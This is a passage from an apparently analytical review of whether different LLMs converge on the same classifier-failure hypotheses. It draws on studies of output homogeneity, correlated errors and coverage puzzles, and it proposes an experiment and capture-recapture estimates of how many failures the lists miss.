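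Some of those differences may be only in wording. If one LLM names "ocean" and another names "lake", the grid shows a disagreement, even though both have identified the classifier's reliance on water. Ghosh and colleagues themselves treat the ocean, lakes and beaches as the same visual concept when they compare different classifiers. Matching by attribute can therefore understate agreement between LLMs, while matching by column, as in SMART, can overstate it.

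Ghosh and colleagues also used each LLM's hypotheses to repair the classifiers. Worst-group accuracy was over 80% on most datasets whichever LLM they used. It was nearly identical for all four on birds and portraits, but higher with GPT-4o and Gemini than with the other two on medical images. Different hypotheses can still lead to similar accuracy. For example, hypotheses about boats, lakes and the ocean will select many of the same photos, so retraining on any of them should help with the same weakness. The gap on medical images suggests that the choice of LLM matters more when the task requires specialist knowledge.

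A more thorough study would cost little. Running all four LLMs on the six datasets cost $3.05, including $2.51 for GPT-4o. At those prices, running each LLM 20 times on every dataset would cost about $61.

### Equal scores from three LLMs

Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on NICO++ with hypotheses from three LLMs. Precision@10 was 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the choice of LLM matters little and that performance depends mainly on the model that decides which images fit a hypothesis. The figures support this for scores, since changing the image-matching model had a much larger effect.

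The three LLMs could have written different lists and still had similar Precision@10 scores, because Precision@10 counts only the best match for each true slice. Suppose the true slice is birds on water and two LLMs write 30 hypotheses each. One list includes "a duck on a pond", the other includes "a bird swimming", and the lists have nothing else in common. If both phrases pick out the right images, both lists score 1.0, although they share at most one idea in 30.

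On the benchmark of object detector errors, for example, the hypotheses GH-ESD generated from the task description alone scored almost the same as HiBug2's combinations of tags, although the two lists look very different. HiBug2 scored the same with GPT-5.2 as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when Zhang and colleagues counted only the top five images, it scored 0.73 with GPT-5.2 and 0.77 with Gemini. The number of images counted can therefore affect whether two LLMs appear equally good.

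NICO++ is also an easy test for the LLMs, because the prompt lists both the six categories of object and the six kinds of surroundings. An LLM could include every known failure by pairing each category with each kind of surroundings, which takes only 36 phrases. Three capable LLMs would probably do about equally well at this even if they would propose very different failures without the lists.

The benchmark of detector errors would be a better test, because its prompt gives the LLM only the object's name and three types of error: detecting something that isn't the object, missing the object, and mistaking it for something else. The LLM has to come up with specific failures itself, such as those on closed umbrellas or faces in mirrors. To compare the LLMs' lists, researchers could reuse the prompt Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini to match slices to the experts' failures. It requires the objects,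 context, conditions and actions to agree, so "non-upright face" matches "faces with extreme head tilt" but not "bicycle lying on ground". People would need to check a sample of Gemini's decisions, but unlike matching by column, this method should treat younger and older patients as different groups.

Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of only 14% between two sets of hypotheses within GH-ESD, one based on the task description and the other on image captions, even though the same LLM helped produce both. They don't explain how they counted matches, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 40% to 80% for SMART. We would also expect the two sets to differ somewhat, since the caption-based hypotheses don't start from suspected failures. Still, such a low overlap suggests that changing an LLM's input may alter its list more than switching to another LLM.

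## Why would different models converge on the same hypotheses?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well in SMART, and Rauba and colleagues suggest this is because the space of possible failures may be "somewhat limited". As evidence, they point to the similarity of the two LLMs' hypotheses, but the LLMs could also have missed the same failures.

The suggestion is also ambiguous. A table with 12 columns limits what an LLM can propose, and a well-informed person may find few failures plausible. Neither means that the classifier has few real failures, as the example of the students in London shows.

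At least five other explanations are possible, and several could be true at once. Two concern how LLMs are trained. Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people like. For each explanation, the table shows what should make the lists less alike if that explanation is right.

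| Explanation | What should make the lists less alike |
|---|---|
| Few plausible failures exist | Only a different task; informed people would write much the same lists |
| The prompt steers every LLM the same way | Rewording the prompt or reordering the columns |
| Every LLM reads the same evidence | Giving each LLM different captions, rows or errors |
| The LLMs learned from overlapping text | Using LLMs trained on different text |
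| Post-training narrows their answers | Using base models |
| The request rewards conventional answers | Asking for less obvious failures |

### The prompt and the request for likely failures

SMART sends every LLM the same prompt, which emphasizes societal bias and lists the columns in a fixed order. When Rauba and colleagues hid the column names of a medical table, the LLM guessed that two of the columns might be race and gender, and both times gave societal bias as the reason for the suspected failure. The table seems to have held prostate cancer records, in which every patient is male. The data could hardly have suggested these hypotheses, so they probably came from the prompt or from the LLM's general tendencies.

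Shared evidence has a similar effect, as with LADDER's sentences about bamboo forests.

Asking LLMs for likely failures can make them agree for good reasons. Rauba and colleagues describe SMART as taking the N most likely failures from the LLM, which is what a user who can run only ten tests would want. Suppose a classifier could fail on any of 100 groups. Ten of the groups each have a 30% chance of being a failure, and the other 90 each have a 5% chance. Any proposer that knows these odds will list the same ten groups, so the overlap between lists will be 100%. On average, 3 of those ten groups and 4.5 of the other 90 will be failures, so the lists will miss 60% of the failures even though they match.

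One way to tell this kind of informed agreement from mere habit is to give LLMs questions that have no most likely answer.

### Open-ended questions

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. They asked more than 70 LLMs 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and report on 25 of the LLMs in detail. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the answers are unrelated.

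Jiang and colleagues found that when an LLM answered the same question several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different LLMs, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause, but mention that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other LLMs.

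For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different questions had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison is too easy. An advertisement for a new religion will differ from an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the air, whoever writes them. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison as a guide to the similarity scale, not a matched baseline.

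Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers from 43 of the LLMs and looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having an LLM label each answer's main idea.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
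| Same question, different ideas (by cluster) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, different ideas (by label) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. Still, 61% is two to three times the share for answers with different ideas, even though the sampling method is supposed to increase variety. The shared question explains much, but not all, of the similarity. Finding out whether the rest is unusual would require human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some online but discarded them because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

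Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize the measurements, and they don't deny that LLMs often give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues had described the LLMs' metaphors for time as two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors and found that 90% of the original answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In a new set of answers from 15 newer LLMs, 81% mentioned a river. On this question the LLMs agree even more than "two clusters" suggests, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be concentrated too.

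When measuring whether models converge on the same failure hypotheses, it is safer to match hypotheses by the groups they name than by embedding similarity. Two hypotheses about one classifier share a subject and often most of their wording, so embeddings would probably rate "the classifier underperforms on younger patients" and "the classifier underperforms on older patients" as very similar, although they name opposite groups.

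### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured agreement between models without embeddings, by asking for a single word and counting identical answers. The prompts covered 96 categories, as in "Name a tree", and 105 LLMs answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. The most common answer accounted for at least 80% of answers in 28 categories and 58% in the median category. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

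Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Parikh could compare the LLMs' answers with human ones. Around 2004, psychologists had asked American students to list members of various categories and recorded which answer each student gave first. In the 20 matching categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the LLMs' answers but 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 31% of the students said oak first, so two randomly chosen students would both say it about 10% of the time. Two randomly chosen LLM answers would both be oak about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the students were writing long lists and the LLMs were giving one word, but the gap is large.

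These results weaken the inference that a classifier has few failures because different LLMs list similar ones. Nearly all the LLMs chose the same tree, although there are hundreds. They weren't simply repeating the most common word, since the favourite answer was the one that appears most often in text, among all the answers the LLMs gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the LLMs had picked among those answers in proportion to how often each appears in text, the favourite would have received 12% of the answers on average instead of 63%. Overlapping training text may still cause the agreement, but it would have to do so through how texts use a word, for example as a typical tree, rather than how often they use it.

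The census also shows that LLMs can agree without being asked for a typical answer. When Parikh asked 44 LLMs for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain question, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The agreement also extends beyond the most common answer. When LLMs named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time, so longer lists of hypotheses might keep overlapping after the first few items.

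Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit when they reworded the request for a metaphor. One version told the LLM that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of what most language models would write and do something else. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that could easily be chance. Rewording the prompt clearly affects how often LLMs give their most common answer, but it is less clear that it produces more ideas.

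A one-word answer is most like the first hypothesis on a list, and LLMs seem to agree less on first hypotheses than on trees. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for example, began their lists for the British cancer data with opposite age groups. Column names and a task description give an LLM more to work from than the word "tree", so its general habits should matter less. Reasoning before answering may not weaken those habits, though. In the census, 22 of the 25 LLMs whose reasoning Parikh could switch off gave more conventional answers with it on.

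### Base models and post-training

Researchers often blame post-training for how similar LLMs' answers are. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with stages that reward preferred or correct ones. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined when the similarity appears. They tested two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after every stage, on the 100 questions from Jiang and colleagues.

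After supervised fine-tuning alone, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7 for most questions, and the later training stages raised it only slightly. Answers can score 0.7 without containing the same ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. This is less of a problem when comparing stages, because the questions are the same at every stage.

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning creates favourite answers or only brings out existing ones. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still developed a clear favourite for four of the five. Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor matched the model's existing favourite, that favourite rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When they added an unusual metaphor instead,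 such as time as a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data contained it five to seven times.

Base models can show the same favourites without any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues had the Llama base model complete "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, the base models of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. All three models most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge, but their favourites for nostalgia differed: a time machine, a blanket and a ghost.

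Parikh reports similar results for one-word answers. The share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 LLMs rose from 23% in the base model of OLMo 3.1 32B to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed. Part of this rise came from the model learning to answer questions, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't increase that percentage, but in the 32B model it gave the most common answer a larger share of the probability.

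"Serendipity" is an exception. The 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts to pick a word, while the fine-tuned model chose it 14% of the time. By the end of post-training this had fallen to 2%, so a later training stage can also make a favourite word less frequent.

Together, the two studies suggest that the original training text mostly determines which answers LLMs favour, and that post-training mostly determines how strongly they favour them. The link to the original text is an inference, because neither study traced those answers back to it. Fortier and colleagues tested only metaphors on five topics and fine-tuned only one small model.

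If failure hypotheses follow the same pattern as metaphors, the failures that base models propose most often will be much the same as those from chatbots, but base models will propose other failures more often than chatbots do. The most common proposals would probably include failures on elderly patients and ethnic minorities, since so much has been written about classifiers failing these groups. The papers on SMART, LADDER and GH-ESD don't compare base and post-trained versions of the same LLM, so this is a guess.

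### Agreement on wrong answers

Failure hypotheses can be right or wrong, so LLMs might converge on some because they are right. If LLMs agreed only for that reason, their mistakes would have little in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the multiple-choice answers of several hundred LLMs. On one set of questions, when two LLMs were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

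LLMs from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate LLMs also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this holds for failure hypotheses, LLMs will propose more similar ones as they become more accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Among its 15 LLMs, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single LLM was right on 91% and at least one LLM was right on 98%. Failure hypotheses can be tested on data instead of put to a vote, and a test can confirm a good hypothesis that a vote would discard because only one LLM proposed it.

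Random choice is a weak baseline for these comparisons because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who half know a subject would probably choose the same ones. The two papers show that LLMs share mistakes, but not that they share more of them than people do.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does make a comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The high figure may owe a lot to the way the paper measures errors. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1, then all forecasters are wrong in the same direction whenever an event surprises them. Imagine two forecasters who pick their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points,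 on questions where half the events happen. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecast is 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

The models would appear to reason similarly although they have nothing in common. The human figures come from other research and may concern different kinds of questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much such correlations matter. They apply it to pairs of LLMs that both accept the same false claim, but it works equally well for failures that two proposers both miss. If the proposers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the real failures, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

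m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two proposers each miss 60% of the failures. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 36% of failures. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between LLMs of the same family and 0.26 between LLMs of different families. Those correlations would raise the share that both miss to 45% for the same family and 42% for different families, so choosing an LLM from another family would reduce it by only three percentage points. If each proposer missed only 50% of the failures, the share that both miss would fall to 34%, even with the same-family correlation.

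The correlations are only illustrative, because they come from true-or-false judgements that the researchers read from the internal activity of 15 open-weight LLMs. Whether two models came from the same family also made little difference in that study. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Another method of reading the activity gave 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

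SMART's results include a small example of LLMs agreeing on a wrong answer. For the American cancer records, GPT-4 and all four open-weight LLMs named conservative management and other illnesses, but the tests in the sample report supported only the first. A real failure can explain their agreement on conservative management but not on other illnesses. This example covers one classifier and one cut-off, but anyone with the lists and the data could make the same comparison for every hypothesis. If LLMs agree as often on hypotheses that fail the test as on those that pass, the number of real failures doesn't explain their agreement.

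### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a better experiment, researchers would plant failures in classifiers by scrambling the training labels of chosen groups. Some groups should be conventional, such as patients over 75, and others real but unconventional, such as patients who had their first appointment in August. Before the experiment, independent experts would rate how much they expect each failure. The groups should be about the same size and lose about the same amount of accuracy, so that the unconventional failures are no harder to detect. Some classifiers should have only unconventional failures, and the researchers would need to check that these classifiers do well on patients over 75, so that proposing that group is a mistake.

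Column names alone don't reveal what the researchers planted, so each LLM should be tested under three conditions: with no information about errors, with a sample of the classifier's real errors, and with randomly chosen rows presented as errors. If the LLMs name the August patients when given the real errors but not when given the random rows, they are responding to the evidence. If they name elderly patients in all three conditions, that hypothesis comes from habit or the prompt. Giving two LLMs different samples of the same classifier's errors would show how much of their agreement comes from seeing the same rows.

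To test how much the prompt contributes to the agreement, the researchers could use four wordings: SMART's original, the same text without its suggested reasons, a request for the most likely failures, and a request for real failures that an expert would not expect. They should also shuffle the columns. If different models give similar lists for the same wording, but the lists change with the wording, the prompt causes much of the agreement. Asking for unexpected failures might just produce a new shared answer, like durian among the fruits. Comparing the lists with the planted failures would show whether asking this way helps LLMs find real failures.

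The proposers should include base models from several developers and the versions published after each stage of post-training. Every model should complete the same opening, such as "This classifier makes more errors on the following groups:", because base models can't reliably follow instructions. Agreement between base models from different developers would suggest that their training text overlaps, and a rise in agreement after supervised fine-tuning would suggest that post-training contributes. The test should be repeated with different openings, since a few friendly words were enough to change the metaphors.

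The experiment would produce 17,280 lists, from 20 runs of each combination of 12 classifiers, three conditions, four wordings and six models. Rauba and colleagues estimated that five hypotheses from GPT-4 cost two cents. At that price, the experiment would cost about $350, and somewhat more for the prompts that include errors.

The human baseline would account for most of the expense. Clinicians and data analysts would receive the same information as the LLMs and write lists of the same length, working alone and under supervision so that nobody could consult an LLM. If their lists overlapped as much as the LLMs' lists and named the same groups, Rauba and colleagues would have a good case that few failures are plausible. If the human lists varied more, the researchers would still have to test the hypotheses that the LLMs hadn't proposed, because bad guesses can also make lists vary. Only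 hypotheses that matched planted failures or passed a test on new data would show that the LLMs had missed something an informed person could have suggested.

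## How much of the space of possible failures do the lists cover?

If LLMs' lists covered most of a classifier's failures, it would matter less that LLMs propose the same ones. But nobody knows the total number of failures, and it depends partly on how you count them. A detector that misses closed umbrellas will miss closed umbrellas on chairs and closed umbrellas in the rain, which could count as one failure or three.

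Researchers measure coverage against something they can count, such as a list written by experts or the full set of solutions to a puzzle. Statisticians can also estimate the total number of items from how much two incomplete lists overlap.

### Failures that experts described

The benchmark of detector errors from Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a full list of failures for real models. Three researchers drew up its 21 kinds of failure from the pooled errors of four object detectors. GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 19 of the 21, a recall of 0.90, and HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags covered 15, a recall of 0.71. Gemini accepted 74% of GH-ESD's hypotheses and 36% of HiBug2's combinations as matches, so about 75 hypotheses covered GH-ESD's 19 failures and about 1,320 combinations covered HiBug2's 15.

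The recall of 0.90 covers only failures that the experts noticed and could put into words. The experts have probably read many of the papers that LLMs are trained on, so they may overlook the same failures as the LLMs. If a detector failed in a way that none of the three experts recognised, the benchmark removed those errors, and no method could find them. A hypothesis about such a failure counts as wrong, so some of the 26% of GH-ESD's hypotheses that matched nothing may have been true of the original detectors.

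Gemini both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, which may favor GH-ESD. But its mistakes could also favor HiBug2, because a failure counts as found after a single match and HiBug2's longer list has more chances to produce a false one. If Gemini wrongly accepted one unrelated slice in 100, HiBug2's list could gain more than 20 false matches and GH-ESD's would probably gain none.

Recall also changes with the definition of a match. For each of the 21 failures, Zhang and colleagues list the GH-ESD hypothesis whose ten top-ranked images fit best. GH-ESD covered all 21 failures if one correct image is enough, 18 if five of the ten must be correct, and 12 if eight must be correct. For strollers mistaken for bicycles, the best hypothesis was "folding bicycle", with two correct images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, which is partly why they rely on Precision@10.

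Finally, 21 failures are too few to estimate coverage precisely. Even if the experts' failures were a random sample of all the detectors' failures, finding 19 of the 21 would be consistent with true coverage anywhere from about 71% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues don't claim their hypotheses are complete, and they note that the possible failures of a deployed model are open-ended.

Recall may also be lower for a model with many failures than for one with few. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested this on code with known security flaws. Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw, but 46% in files with nine. Almost everything it reported was correct, so it was stopping too early. The models in this test are now old, and they were reading the code itself, which is easier than guessing failures from column names. SMART showed a similar decline when Rauba and colleagues planted three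 failures instead of one, although the LLM's list probably didn't cause it.

### Puzzles with a complete answer key

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of puzzle in which many answers fit the same evidence and a computer can list them all. (This Chen is not the developer of HiBug.)

In the causal task, the LLM receives a list of which parts of a system change when each part is disturbed, and it proposes diagrams of what affects what. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. Then A must affect B directly and B must affect C directly, but A may or may not affect C directly, so two diagrams fit. In the block task, the LLM receives a top view of a grid that shows which squares are occupied, and it proposes stacks of blocks that would produce the same view. If three squares are occupied and each stack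 can be one to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit. In the genetic task, the LLM writes logical expressions, such as "mother AND NOT father", that predict a trait in the offspring from the same trait in the parents.

Chen and colleagues normally request as many proposals as there are valid answers. They measure validity, the share of proposals that fit the evidence, and uniqueness, the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Their third measure, recovery, corresponds to coverage:

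recovery = number of different valid proposals / number of valid answers

The strongest LLMs tested, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, recovered nearly everything on small sets, including at least 95% of the 27 block arrangements. On larger sets, they recovered 58% to 72% of 160 causal diagrams and 65% to 79% of 125 block arrangements. All their proposals on the larger sets were valid, so they fell short only because they repeated proposals.

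Chen and colleagues report that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro explored only 60–70% of the valid answers, and that duplicates were the main problem. The hardest version of the genetic task doesn't quite fit that summary. The table shows the outcomes per 100 proposals, calculated from average validity and recovery.

| LLM | New and valid | Valid but repeated | Not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 17 | 35 |
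| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 5 | 48 |
| Grok-4 | 37 | 4 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 54 | 32 |

GPT-4o mostly repeated itself, but the stronger models wasted more of their proposals on expressions that broke the rules or didn't fit the evidence. The models also kept to simple expressions. GPT-5 recovered 68% of the valid expressions with up to three logical operators, and no model recovered any with four or five.

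The percentages may overstate how much these missing expressions matter. In one example with a single observation, Chen and colleagues count 40 valid expressions. Each expression takes two yes-or-no inputs, so there are four pairs of inputs and 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of output. The observation fixes one of the four outputs, which leaves eight patterns. The 40 expressions therefore make at most eight different sets of predictions, and the rest duplicate these. Chen and colleagues merge simple rewritings, such as a change in the order of the inputs, but count other equivalent expressions separately because they describe different mechanisms. A list of failures counted this way might include both "older patients" and "patients who are not younger".

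The same example shows that LLMs are unreliable at assessing whether their own lists are complete. GPT-4o stopped after nine of the 40 expressions, with a claim that it had covered everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after 23 and Grok-4 after 22, both with the explanation that this was enough.

### Why extra proposals add so little

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how quickly repeated requests can reveal new answers. If an LLM gives answer h with probability p(h), and each proposal is independent of the others, the expected number of different answers after N proposals is

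E[C_N] = Σ (1 − (1 − p(h))^N)

Now suppose that K favourite answers make up a share α of the probability. The favourites can add at most K different answers, and on average only N(1 − α) of the proposals will be anything else, so

E[C_N] ≤ K + N(1 − α)

If a classifier has 100 real failures and 95% of an LLM's proposals name one of the same ten, 20 proposals will name at most 11 different failures on average, and 100 proposals at most 15. Naming 50 would take at least 800 proposals, or about 1,060 if the other 90 failures are equally likely to be proposed. Each extra proposal adds fewer new failures on average than the one before, because it is more likely to be a repeat. A failure that has zero probability of being proposed will never appear, however many proposals the LLM makes.

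This limit doesn't describe the experiments very well, though. If an LLM chose evenly and independently among 160 valid diagrams, it would repeat some by chance, and 160 proposals would recover only about 63% of the diagrams. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered more than 70%, so their proposals can't have been independent. Chen and colleagues call the proposals independent in one place but write elsewhere that the LLM receives its earlier ones. If it does, more than a quarter of these two models' diagrams repeated one already in the prompt, which suggests trouble keeping track of a long list as much as a strong preference for a few answers.

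The limit applies more directly to the pooled results of several SMART runs than to a single run, where the LLM can avoid repeating itself.

Neither more randomness nor more proposals helped much on the hardest genetic task. Raising Gemini's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased its recovery only from 46% to 50%. With three times as many proposals, recovery changed by less than two percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 and fell by ten points for Gemini. Extending a list can't remove answers already on it, so Gemini's drop must come from comparing separate runs, which shows how noisy these figures are. Changing how a model is trained may help more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much higher recovery on the HypoSpace tasks after a change to the training objective.

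### Newer models and the same question 512 times

Newer LLMs solve such problems more reliably, but their answers still vary little. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on problems with many correct solutions. In one type, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is.

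If solution c makes up a share q_c of a model's correct answers, the chance that two correct answers use the same solution is Σ q_c². The inverse, 1/Σ q_c², is the effective number of solutions. It equals 4 if a model uses four solutions equally often and is close to 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. All seven models had an effective number below 1.5 on problems with up to 355 known solutions.

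GPT-5.6 Sol answered the harder colouring problems 1,024 times without a mistake, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. d'Aliberti and colleagues then gave it a set of problems, asking each one 512 times. The number of different solutions levelled off far below the number available. The programming problems had several hundred valid outputs on average, but 512 answers included only one to four of them. In a separate test, they switched off the model's reasoning and raised the temperature from 0 to 2. The average number of different correct solutions in eight answers rose from 0.67 to 1.15, while accuracy fell from 62% to 56%.

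Each request was separate and didn't include the model's earlier answers. The results therefore show which solution a model tends to give, not how many it could list if asked. They are most relevant to users who rerun the same prompt hoping to find new failures.

### Names that no model mentions

The puzzles come with rules for checking an answer, whereas an LLM that proposes failures has to rely mainly on what it knows. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested knowledge more directly in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked ten LLMs, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, to name or write about a well-known person from one of six professions. They collected 100 answers from each LLM to each of six prompts per profession, and compared the resulting 6,000 answers per profession with Wikipedia's lists.

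| Profession | People on Wikipedia's list | Named by any of the ten LLMs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women philosophers | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemists | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientists | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicists | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poets | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composers | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

Some of the low coverage is reasonable, because the prompts asked for well-known people and most of the 4,983 composers aren't well known. But none of the LLMs named Hans Zimmer or John Williams, who are among the most famous composers alive. When asked for articles about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote all 100 about Stephen Hawking. Kirsten and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models kept giving Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs are known.

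Asking for a different answer each time greatly increases variety. With ordinary requests, ten answers to the same prompt contained an average of 2.9 different valid names, compared with 8.2 when the user followed each answer with "Can you suggest a different person?" Temperature had much less effect. At a higher setting, Gemini 3 changed the wording of its story about a chemist, but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier.

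Kirsten and colleagues also tried a stricter method, starting a new conversation each round and listing all the names to avoid. After 100 rounds, Gemini 3 had given an average of 88 valid names and Qwen 3 had given 31. Across all the LLMs, 22% of rounds produced no new name, usually because the LLM repeated one that the prompt had ruled out. So the range of answers an LLM can reach depends on the prompt, and its first few answers can greatly understate what it could list.

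A less obvious drawback of the stricter method is that different LLMs' lists overlap more. After ten rounds, it had produced about 130 names per LLM over all the prompts, compared with about 136 for the simple follow-up question. But the ten LLMs together had named only 275 different people with the stricter method and 511 with the follow-up question. Telling LLMs to avoid the obvious names seems to lead them to the same less obvious ones.

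### Estimating a total from two lists

All these measurements need a reference list, which a developer with a new classifier won't have. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish, so they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

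Suppose two LLMs each name 20 real failures, and 15 are on both lists. The second list contains 75% of the failures on the first. If it also contains 75% of all the failures, then its 20 failures are 75% of the total, which must be about 27:

N = n₁n₂ / m = 20 × 20 / 15 ≈ 26.7

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of failures they share. The two lists together contain 25 failures, so the LLMs seem to have missed only about two. A version of the formula more accurate for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives almost the same answer.

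The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that a failure on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. LLMs that tend to propose the same failures violate this assumption. Suppose the classifier has 100 failures, but both LLMs can propose only the same 27, and each lists 20 of those at random. The lists will share about 15 failures, and the estimate will again be 27. This is an accurate estimate of how many failures the LLMs can propose, but it leaves out the 73 that neither can. Two independent lists of 20 drawn from all 100 failures would share only about four.

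A weaker tendency for two models to propose the same failures also lowers the estimated total. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between the mistakes of LLMs from different families. If two lists had that correlation and each contained 40 of 100 failures, they would share about 22, instead of the 16 expected if they were independent, and the estimated total would be 72 instead of 100.

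Theodoro (2026) reviews these weaknesses in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The best known is dependence between lists, but the classic formulas also underestimate the total when some items are easier to find than others. This is likely with failures, since one affecting elderly patients is easier to guess than one affecting patients first seen in August. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence, but they still have to make an assumption about the items on no list, and the data can't test that assumption.

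Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations using two lists, one of citations by label and one of citations by name. Only 21% of the citations by label were also on the list by name, partly because an author who has cited something by label doesn't need to cite it by name. Lists of failures would also overlap too little if someone showed one LLM the failures another had proposed and asked for different ones.

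### Trying the formula on real lists

The formula can be tried on two lists that Kirsten and colleagues got from a single LLM, GPT-4o. Using the stricter method with two slightly different prompts, they got 79 and 77 names of computer scientists, 52 of which were on both lists. The formula gives 79 × 77 / 52 ≈ 117. That is a believable estimate of how many computer scientists GPT-4o would name in response to such prompts, but Wikipedia lists 708. The ten LLMs together named 125 with ordinary requests, so other LLMs can name people that GPT-4o apparently would not, though perhaps not many.

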